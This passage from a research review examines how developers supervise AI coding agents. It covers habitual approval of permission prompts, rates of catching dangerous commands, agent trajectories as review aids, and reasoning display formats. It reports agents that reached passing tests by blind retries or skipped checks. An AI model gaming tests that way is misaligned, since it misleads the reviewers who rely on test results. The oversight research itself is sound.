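Since participants couldn't check everything, they used shortcuts when reviewing. Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four, and the bug fix shows how each could fail:

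| Rule of thumb | How it could fail in the bug fix |
|---|---|
| The agent did what its plan describes | The agent completed every step, but changed a function that other code uses |
| Code that passes its tests is correct | None of the 12 tests covers group bookings |
| A quick look will reveal any problem | The added character looks harmless |
| It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar ground | A new employee has never heard of the group rule |

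The first rule is risky because about a third of the runs with a perfect plan still gave a wrong result in He and colleagues' experiment with everyday tasks. But it isn't clear how firmly developers believe the rule. The participant quoted most fully on it said he looked at the plan, ignored the agent's thinking and cared only about what the agent had done in the end. He may have been checking results instead of reasoning, which is often sensible.

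Several participants knew that the second rule is only as reliable as the tests. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code at all. People would still have review work to do, because someone would have to realise that group bookings need a test. When the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

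The fourth rule shows that developers can read code without really checking it. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that the code "looked legit". Another participant gave the same request to two agents and was more confident if their answers were similar. This check is useful if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but agents built on similar models may well make the same ones.

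Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which fits the view that people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain.

### Worries, and an agent that learns when to ask

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 21 people who used coding agents named their main concerns. All but one had programmed for at least eight years.

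| Concern | Respondents (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Subtle bugs that pass review | 13 |
| Losing their own understanding of the code | 12 |
| Security vulnerabilities | 10 |
| The agent using outdated or incorrect information | 9 |

The first two concerns are connected, because a developer who no longer remembers that group bookings share the date function can't learn this from the diff and is more likely to miss the bug. Yet respondents didn't want constant interruptions. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened.

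Shukla and colleagues built Hedwig, a coding agent that learns when to ask before acting. It records a developer's approvals, refusals and corrections, then scores each new action on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has refused similar actions. Depending on the score, Hedwig takes the action, takes it but marks it for later inspection, or asks first. Developers can also set firm limits, such as a folder the agent may never edit.

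The researchers haven't run a formal user study of Hedwig. They invented a cautious and a permissive developer, gave Hedwig 20 made-up decisions from each, and had it make 11 changes to a small program. Another language model judged that the cautious developer would want to be asked about four of the changes. Hedwig asked about those four and two others. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had written instructions to ask about such changes but asked about only two of the four. Hedwig also asked the permissive developer four questions, though none were needed. The test used one run per condition and no real developers, so it shows only that the method can treat two invented developers differently.

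A larger problem is that Hedwig treats approval as a sign of trust. If a developer approves at least 90% of actions, it infers that they want fewer interruptions. But a developer may approve actions out of habit without reading them, and Hedwig would then interrupt them even less often. It also records how carefully people review changes, which might help it detect habitual approvals, but the simulation can't show whether this works for real people.

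### How often developers approve without reading

Usage records suggest that users often approve an agent's actions out of habit. Claude Code's original settings required users to approve every file write and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers need to see how they respond to dangerous requests.

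Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, which is meant to replace most permission prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

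If the testers approved ordinary commands as often as real users do, their sensitivity (d') would be about 0.8 and their response bias (c) about −1.5. They would have had some ability to tell dangerous commands from ordinary ones, but they would have been so inclined to approve commands that this ability rarely stopped them from approving a dangerous one.

The testers had less to lose than most developers, because they were not working on their own projects. Refusals may also have fallen partly because people who click quickly get through more prompts, and so were more likely to reach 50. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making its automatic check the default. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own work as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

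Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, a higher rate than for permission prompts. Developers see a plan before the work starts, when what they want is fresh in their minds, while permission prompts may interrupt them dozens of times a day. The higher rejection rate suggests that people read plans more carefully, but they may reject a plan without finding a mistake in it, because they have changed their minds or want to add a preference, as many of Mozannar and colleagues' participants did.

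Anthropic reports that 62% of users have told Claude Code to stop asking about commands or have used a mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

### How experience changes supervision

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased with experience, from about 5% of the agent's steps to about 9%.

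Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing and seldom needs to interrupt it. But people who were comfortable with automatic approval from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions. The interruption rate is also ambiguous, because users may interrupt an agent to add a request as well as to stop a mistake.

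In Anthropic's later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each user message led, on average, to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output from the agent. Reading that much text takes about ten minutes, and a typical session has four such rounds.

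People with more expertise in the task had even more to review. A typical message from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts' sessions were also more likely to end in verifiable success, such as passing tests. But the analysis measured success from the session's transcript, so it can't show whether experts let fewer bugs through. It would count the hotel bug fix as a success if the 12 tests passed and the developer saved the change.

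Records of what happens to the code are a little more informative. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, found that only about 60% of the code agents produced was in the versions users saved, so developers don't keep everything an agent writes. However, some of the missing code may have been correct but unwanted, or an early attempt that the agent itself replaced. The records also don't show what developers read before keeping or discarding code.

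### What the trajectory adds to the diff

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the record of an agent's work, its trajectory, helps a reviewer find problems that are hard to see in the diff. The reviewer was a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the experiment can show that the trajectory contains useful information, but not that people use it.

Three coding models each completed the same 113 programming tasks, which produced 339 changes. Another model run compared each change with a known solution and listed the problems it found, 882 in all. The reviewer then examined every change in two different review programs, without seeing the solution or the list. It always had the diff and the rest of the program's code. The researchers varied what else it received and how it used this material:

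| Additional material | Average share of listed problems found | Total found (of 1,764) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 428 |
| Full trajectory | 25.9% | 490 |
| Full trajectory, consulted only after a first look at the code | 27.1% | 505 |
| Full trajectory, with instructions to pick out useful evidence first | 27.8% | 525 |
| Only the user's and agent's messages | 29.0% | 545 |
| Questions to check, each linked to evidence in the trajectory | 30.4% | 574 |

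The totals add up the paper's results for both review programs, so they count each of the 882 problems twice. The averages weight each combination of coding model and review program equally.

With the linked questions, the reviewer found about a third more of the listed problems than with the diff alone, though it still missed about two-thirds. The gain didn't come from commenting more, since it wrote 1,994 comments with the questions and 1,945 without them. The improvement was larger for the 51 problems that directly explained why a change had failed its task's official tests. The average share of these that it found rose from 22.9% to 40.4%.

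The full trajectory helped the reviewer much less than a short version that pointed to something worth checking. On code from one of the three models, the reviewer did slightly worse with the full trajectory than without it. Luo and colleagues found that the reviewer had read only about 10% of the trajectory's text.

In one example, a coding agent was adding a feature to a program that converts raw data into structured objects. Developers can give this program their own conversion rules, and the agent wrote that the new feature would still follow them. The reviewer tested that claim with a rule that should always produce 999. The new feature produced 1, so it was ignoring the rule. The agent's message had given the reviewer a specific claim to test, while someone reading only the diff would have had to think of testing custom rules on their own.

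### How far to trust the improvement

An important flaw in the comparison is that the reviewer did not receive the task description when it had only the diff and the code. In every other condition, the trajectory or the messages included the user's request, so some of the improvement may come from knowing what the agent was supposed to do. The hotel developer wrote the request herself, so she would gain only from the rest of the trajectory. A colleague reviewing the change might gain more, but a copy of the request alone might give him much of the benefit.

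The paper also doesn't report how many of the reviewer's comments were wrong. Luo and colleagues argue that a comment missing from their list may still be valid, so counting it as a false alarm would be misleading. But false alarms matter to people who have to read the comments. The paper cites a study of 31,073 responses to an automatic review tool in which developers rejected 56.3% of the tool's comments, partly because some were incorrect, redundant or outside the scope of the change.

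Language models also wrote the list of problems and decided whether the reviewer had found them. In a test on 100 changes that people had already reviewed, this approach recovered about 81% of the reviewers' 126 comments. But in that test the model was given the author's revisions to the code after the review, while in the main experiment it had only a separate solution to the same task. Some of the listed problems may therefore be reasonable differences in design.

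Extra material can also lead a reviewer to miss other problems. For code from one model in one review program, the reviewer found 71 problems whether or not it had the linked questions, 58 only with them, and 28 only without them. Some of this difference is probably chance, since a model may notice different things each time it reviews the same code, but the questions may also have drawn attention away from other parts of the change. Reviews with the questions also took longer, typically three to seven minutes instead of about two.

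### Passing tests after a poor process

A trajectory can also show how an agent arrived at code that passes its tests. Luo and colleagues cite an evaluation by Sahoo and colleagues in which agents retried blindly, skipped checks or worked in a disorderly way in 10.7% of the successful runs in one subset.

Such a process makes passing tests weaker evidence that the code is correct, though the code may still be right, just as an answer can be right despite a flawed step in its reasoning trace. Suppose the hotel agent had tried one date comparison after another until all 12 guest tests passed. The developer would have less reason to expect the code to handle a case the tests don't cover. The diff shows only the final attempt, so she couldn't learn from it that the agent had tried others.

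### Would people catch more defects with the trajectory?

The interviews and usage records can't be used to answer this, and Luo and colleagues' study had no human reviewers. The results for browsing agents are a reason for caution, because people with a full log and several minutes to read it still missed nearly half of the wrong answers. Developers can also run the code. The log might then be more useful, because it can show them what to test, or less useful, because they can find many problems without it.

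A controlled experiment could give two groups of developers the same changes, some correct and some with known defects, along with the original request, the diff and the test results. One group would also get the agent's trajectory. Both groups would need to have the same amount of time, since extra time alone might help one group find more defects. The correct changes would show whether the trajectory makes developers reject good code, for example because the agent made an early mistake and then fixed it.

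A third group could receive the trajectory with the important passages marked. In the hotel example, the first group would see the new date comparison and "12 passed", the second would also have the full log, which includes the failed group test, and the third would have the same log with that failure highlighted. If only the third group caught the bug, developers would understand the evidence but need help finding it. If the third group missed it too, a shorter or better organised log probably wouldn't solve the problem.

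## Which ways of presenting plans and reasoning help people check them?

A clearer display might help a developer notice a failed test that she would overlook in a long log. Designers have tried putting a plan first, drawing the reasoning as a diagram, letting users edit it, and changing what users must do before they accept an answer. People usually like the new formats, but only some have helped them find errors, and few experiments show whether those formats also make people doubt correct work.

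### Six formats with planted errors

Lim and colleagues compared six formats with 50 participants, whom they recruited in university classes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in each format. Applied to the traveller's booking, the formats would look roughly like this:

- Plain steps: "Saver is €138, under the limit. Flexible is €161, over the limit."
- Plan, then solution: "List the rates, remove those over budget, check the cancellation terms", followed by the work itself
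- Subproblems: "Which rates are under €150?", then "Which of those allow free cancellation?"
- Template: a general method for finding the cheapest option that meets several conditions, then the same method with the hotel's details filled in
- Several attempts: separate solutions, with a score for how far they agree
- Direct answer: whatever the model writes when nobody asks for its reasoning

To test error-finding, the researchers showed each participant one problem in all six formats. Only some versions contained a planted error. Participants had to pick the faulty step or answer "No error" or "I cannot determine". On another problem, they rated how much they would rely on the reasoning. At the end, they chose the format they found most helpful overall.

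| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Would rely on it (out of 5) | Noticed an error | Located the error | Doubted correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 11 of 50 | 4.04 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 of 50 | 3.88 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 |
| Subproblems | 11 of 50 | 3.52 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 |
| Template | 7 of 50 | 3.54 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 |
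| Several attempts | 0 of 50 | 3.37 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 46 | 13 of 104 |
| Direct answer | 3 of 50 | 3.32 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 26 | 3 of 24 |

People nearly always noticed when the reasoning contained an error, whatever the format. They could tell flawed reasoning from correct reasoning about equally well with plain steps (d' of about 2.8) and with a plan followed by its solution (d' of about 2.6). The formats differed much more in whether people could say where the error was.

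The paper reports location rates of 95.5% for plain steps and 57.1% for a plan with its solution, but these exclude people who didn't pick a step. Including them lowers the rates to 88% and 50%. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that if the two formats were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. However, six formats allow 15 such comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a gap this large by chance.

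The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. The paper reports a rate of 7.7% (two people) for plain steps and 19.2% (five people) for a plan with its solution. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 40% of the time. The paper also counts "I cannot determine" as a false alarm, so some of these participants may have been unsure rather than mistaken.

A plan may make an error harder to locate because the same mistake can appear twice. Suppose the traveller's agent plans to rely on the free-cancellation filter, then picks the Saver rate because the filter was on. A reader could reasonably mark either line as the error. Even participants who located the error often couldn't name its type. None of the 12 who located it in a plan with its solution named the type correctly, compared with 10 of the 21 who located it in plain steps.

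### What the six-format experiment can't settle

Seeing six versions of one problem probably made errors easier to notice, because participants could compare a flawed version with a correct one. The traveller sees only one account of her booking, so the high detection rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The formats appeared in random order, which should have kept this effect from favouring any of them.

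The researchers also kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, so each planted error was a single change to otherwise sound reasoning. If a model misunderstands the whole task, a plan might reveal this sooner than a list of steps would. Participants didn't have to accept or reject any answers, so the experiment also can't show which format leads to better decisions.

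Lim and colleagues generated each format with a different prompt to GPT-5. They acknowledge that the texts therefore differed in length, wording and detail as well as in structure. For the factual questions, only the subproblem and template formats had planted errors, which makes those two harder to compare with the rest.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats even though plain steps support checking better, but a plan with its solution beat plain steps by only two votes. More specific questions were more useful. Asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 people chose plain steps and six chose a plan with its solution. Asked which format gave them most confidence in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 chose the plan with its solution and four chose plain steps. A designer who asked only about confidence would have picked the plan with its solution,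 even though people failed to locate half the errors in that format.

Visible structure did little to help people agree on what mattered in the reasoning. Participants' agreement on the most important step ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was lowest for the template format, which is meant to make the method explicit. About 60% of people identified a change of approach in a plan with its solution, and 58% did so in plain steps.

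### The same reasoning in a different layout

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that interactive layouts produced better results. Their experiment kept the reasoning the same but varied its presentation. Each of 125 undergraduates checked ten solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats: plain text, highlighted steps that appeared one at a time, lines of simplified code, or a diagram that linked each quantity to the results that depended on it.

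| | Plain text | One step at a time | Code | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly whether the solution was right | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Located the error | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 seconds | 59.5 seconds | 60.1 seconds | 57.9 seconds |

The first row is hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so someone who rejected all ten would have scored 90%, higher than any group. The location rates are stronger evidence, because a reader who simply distrusts every solution still won't know which of its four to seven steps contains the mistake. Readers located the mistake significantly more often with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. No two formats differed significantly in time.

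One reason for caution is that the paper reports the same overall test statistic for all three outcomes, which suggests a copying error. Another is that each participant saw only one correct solution, so the experiment barely tests whether the interactive formats made people doubt correct ones.

How accurately people judged the solutions didn't differ significantly between the three interactive formats. All three kept the problem beside the solution, summarised the problem's main numbers and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared, so much of the benefit may have come from these shared features. An agent could do something similar by keeping the traveller's request for free cancellation visible beside the payment step, so that she can check the rate against her own words without relying on memory.

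Plain text did worst in this experiment, while plain steps did best in Lim and colleagues' experiment. This may be because Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same steps, whereas Lim and colleagues had the model write a different text for each format. A clearer layout could help people check reasoning even if a more elaborate way of reasoning does not. School maths also suits diagrams unusually well, since every step links a few numbers. A diagram of cancellation terms might be no easier to check than the terms themselves.

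### Steps that readers can check separately

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) changed both the text and the layout of a language model's reasoning. Each step repeated the information a reader needed, and its goal, premises and result were labelled. Users could click on a step to see which earlier ones it depended on. If they found a mistake, they could comment on that step, and the model rewrote everything after it.

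The 80 participants each judged four answers to school maths problems, two right and two wrong. The wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, whereas the errors in the previous two experiments were planted.

| | Self-contained steps | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
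| Participants who recognised at least one wrong answer | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
| Wrong answers corrected after feedback, among those participants | 36% | 60% |

Only the gains in usefulness and ease of use were statistically significant, and Schröppel assessed them with one-sided tests, which make an expected improvement easier to confirm. Based on the paper's standard errors, the new format could have reduced accuracy by as much as 17 percentage points or raised it by as much as 5, so a large gain in accuracy is unlikely.

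Nearly two-thirds of the people who read solutions with self-contained steps missed both wrong answers, compared with 44% of the other group. These figures come from the paper's explanation of its sample sizes, and the difference could be due to chance. The two groups' solutions also came from different prompts, so one group's mistakes may have been harder to spot.

Length is a plausible reason for the disappointing results. The model's responses were about three times as long as ordinary ones, although some of the extra text was code for the interface. Schröppel suggests that the longer explanations may have cancelled out the benefit of clearer steps. For example, if every step repeated the traveller's budget, she could check any step by itself, but she would have more to read before reaching the cancellation terms.

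### Organising a long trace

The solutions in these three experiments were short, but a reasoning model can write many pages. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tried to make longer traces manageable by having a second model divide them into four phases: defining the problem, working out a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer. Readers saw a one-sentence summary of each phase and could click through to the original text. One version showed the phases as blocks, and another showed them on a timeline.

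Eighteen people used the blocks, the timeline and the raw text on three different problems. Their median results were:

| | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of their summary of the model's approach (out of 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ease of the task (out of 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Confidence in judging the answer (out of 5) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
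| Logical soundness of the reasoning (out of 5) | 4 | 5 | 4 |

People found both displays easier to work with, and one participant compared the raw trace to a book without chapters. The gain in ease was statistically significant only for the timeline, and the drop in workload was significant only for the blocks. Task times didn't differ significantly.

Some of the comprehension results are weak evidence of understanding. With the new displays, people estimated far more accurately what share of the trace the model had spent on checking, but the displays showed them that figure. On the harder question of where the model became confident in its answer, 13 of the 18 people found the right place with the blocks, 11 with the raw text and only eight with the timeline.

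The blocks and the timeline didn't help people judge whether the answer was right. Participants judged correctly in 17 of 18 cases with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. Felder and colleagues acknowledge that the problems were easy, which left almost no room for improvement. Participants' confidence was also high throughout. A few participants became more doubtful when they saw the model repeatedly checking itself, but most said that understanding the process made them more confident.

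A reader who can describe how a trace is organised may still miss a mistake in it, especially if a summary lists a failed check under "checking". Felder and colleagues recognise that the second model may misinterpret the trace, so they let readers open the original text at any time, but this protects only readers who have a reason to open it.

### Letting users edit the reasoning

Another approach lets users change the reasoning as well as read it. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents HIPPO, a prototype for decisions with uncertain trade-offs. It arranges the model's reasoning as a hierarchy of topics that users can review and modify. In a study with 16 people, Pang and colleagues found that HIPPO let users spot and interrupt mistakes quickly, steer the model towards a response that suited them, and understand its reasoning and output better.

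Editing the agent's reasoning could be useful when it contains a wrong priority rather than a false statement. The traveller's agent wrote that the budget was a hard limit. She could change that line to make free cancellation the hard limit, and the agent might then choose the €161 room or ask her about the extra cost. The edit works only if the model follows it. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, models usually changed their lists after the researchers inserted a sentence into their traces, which suggests that they would often follow such an edit.

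Editing can also make plans worse, as it often did when users edited good plans in He and colleagues' experiment with everyday tasks. Tests of an editing tool therefore need to show whether users' edits fix more problems than they introduce.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

A product can also interrupt the user's decision without changing the text. It might ask for the user's own answer first, delay the AI's answer, or tell the user to check it. Psychologists and designers call these interruptions cognitive forcing functions because they push people to think analytically instead of accepting what they see.

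In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI recommendations more than simple explanations did. But they also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and preferred it. The benefits went disproportionately to people with a high "need for cognition", who tend to enjoy effortful thinking, so a design that worked well on average could do little for people who dislike checking.

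Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tried three interventions with a language model. They recruited 400 people, who each answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again. A control group saw ordinary advice, and the others saw one of these versions:

- a reminder to verify the information, added to every response
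- highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability
- an argument for the answer that did not state the answer, so that users had to work it out

On the LSAT questions, the reminder, the highlighting and the unstated answer all made people less likely to follow wrong advice. Only the reminder significantly improved appropriate reliance, as people also followed more of the correct advice. Highlighting and the unstated answer seemed to make people more reluctant to follow any advice, although the drop in following correct advice was not significant. No intervention improved appropriate reliance on the jar task. People also took significantly longer to process the unstated answer.

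Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance with a ratio:

Appropriate reliance ratio = share of correct advice followed ÷ share of wrong advice followed

This ratio can rise without any improvement in judgement. For example, someone who follows 60% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice might become warier and follow only 23% and 11%. The ratio would rise from 1.5 to about 2.1, but d', which measures how well they tell correct advice from wrong advice, would stay at about 0.5. The reminder's result on the LSAT questions avoids this problem because people also followed more of the correct advice, but it comes from only two questions, and the groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

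Across all groups, people answered 36.0% of the LSAT questions correctly alone and 46.1% with advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the advice had it. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they made the right choice. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears on every response, as may have happened with Claude Code's permission prompts.

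The experiment doesn't show whether answering first helps, because every group did, including the control group. The evidence for it is still Green and Chen's older study, in which people made the best decisions when they answered first. There is little evidence on delays with language models. Sun and colleagues found no significant effect from delaying the rationale, but their participants could already see the answer.

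Answering first also makes little sense for the traveller, because she has no hotel in mind. But she knows what she asked for, so just before payment the agent could ask her to open the rate's terms and confirm that she can cancel. This is more specific than a general reminder to verify information, and it sends her to evidence outside the agent's account. None of these experiments compared specific requests like this with general reminders.

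### Results for each format

Each row below compares a format with the plainer text in the same experiment, so figures can't be compared across rows. The plan, subproblem and template formats come from Lim et al., the diagram from Zhou et al., the self-contained steps from Schröppel, and the blocks and timeline from Felder et al.

| Format | Liked | Trusted | Errors found | Correct work wrongly doubted |
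|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solution | 13 votes against 11 | 3.88 against 4.04 out of 5 | Located 50% against 88% | 19% against 8%, too few cases to tell |
| Subproblems | 11 votes each | 3.52 against 4.04 out of 5 | Located 73% against 88% | 21% against 8%, too few cases to tell |
| Template | 7 votes against 11 | 3.54 against 4.04 out of 5 | Located 44% against 88% | 17% against 8%, too few cases to tell |
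| Diagram | Most satisfying of four formats | Not rated | Located 85% against 66% | Barely tested |
| Self-contained steps | More useful and easier to use | No clear difference | No improvement, possibly fewer | Not reported separately |
| Trace in blocks | Favourite of 11 people, against 1 for raw text | Equal confidence, reasoning rated slightly sounder | No difference in judging easy answers | Not reported separately |
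| Trace on a timeline | Favourite of 6 people, against 1 for raw text | Slightly lower confidence, soundness rated the same | No clear difference in judging easy answers | Not reported separately |
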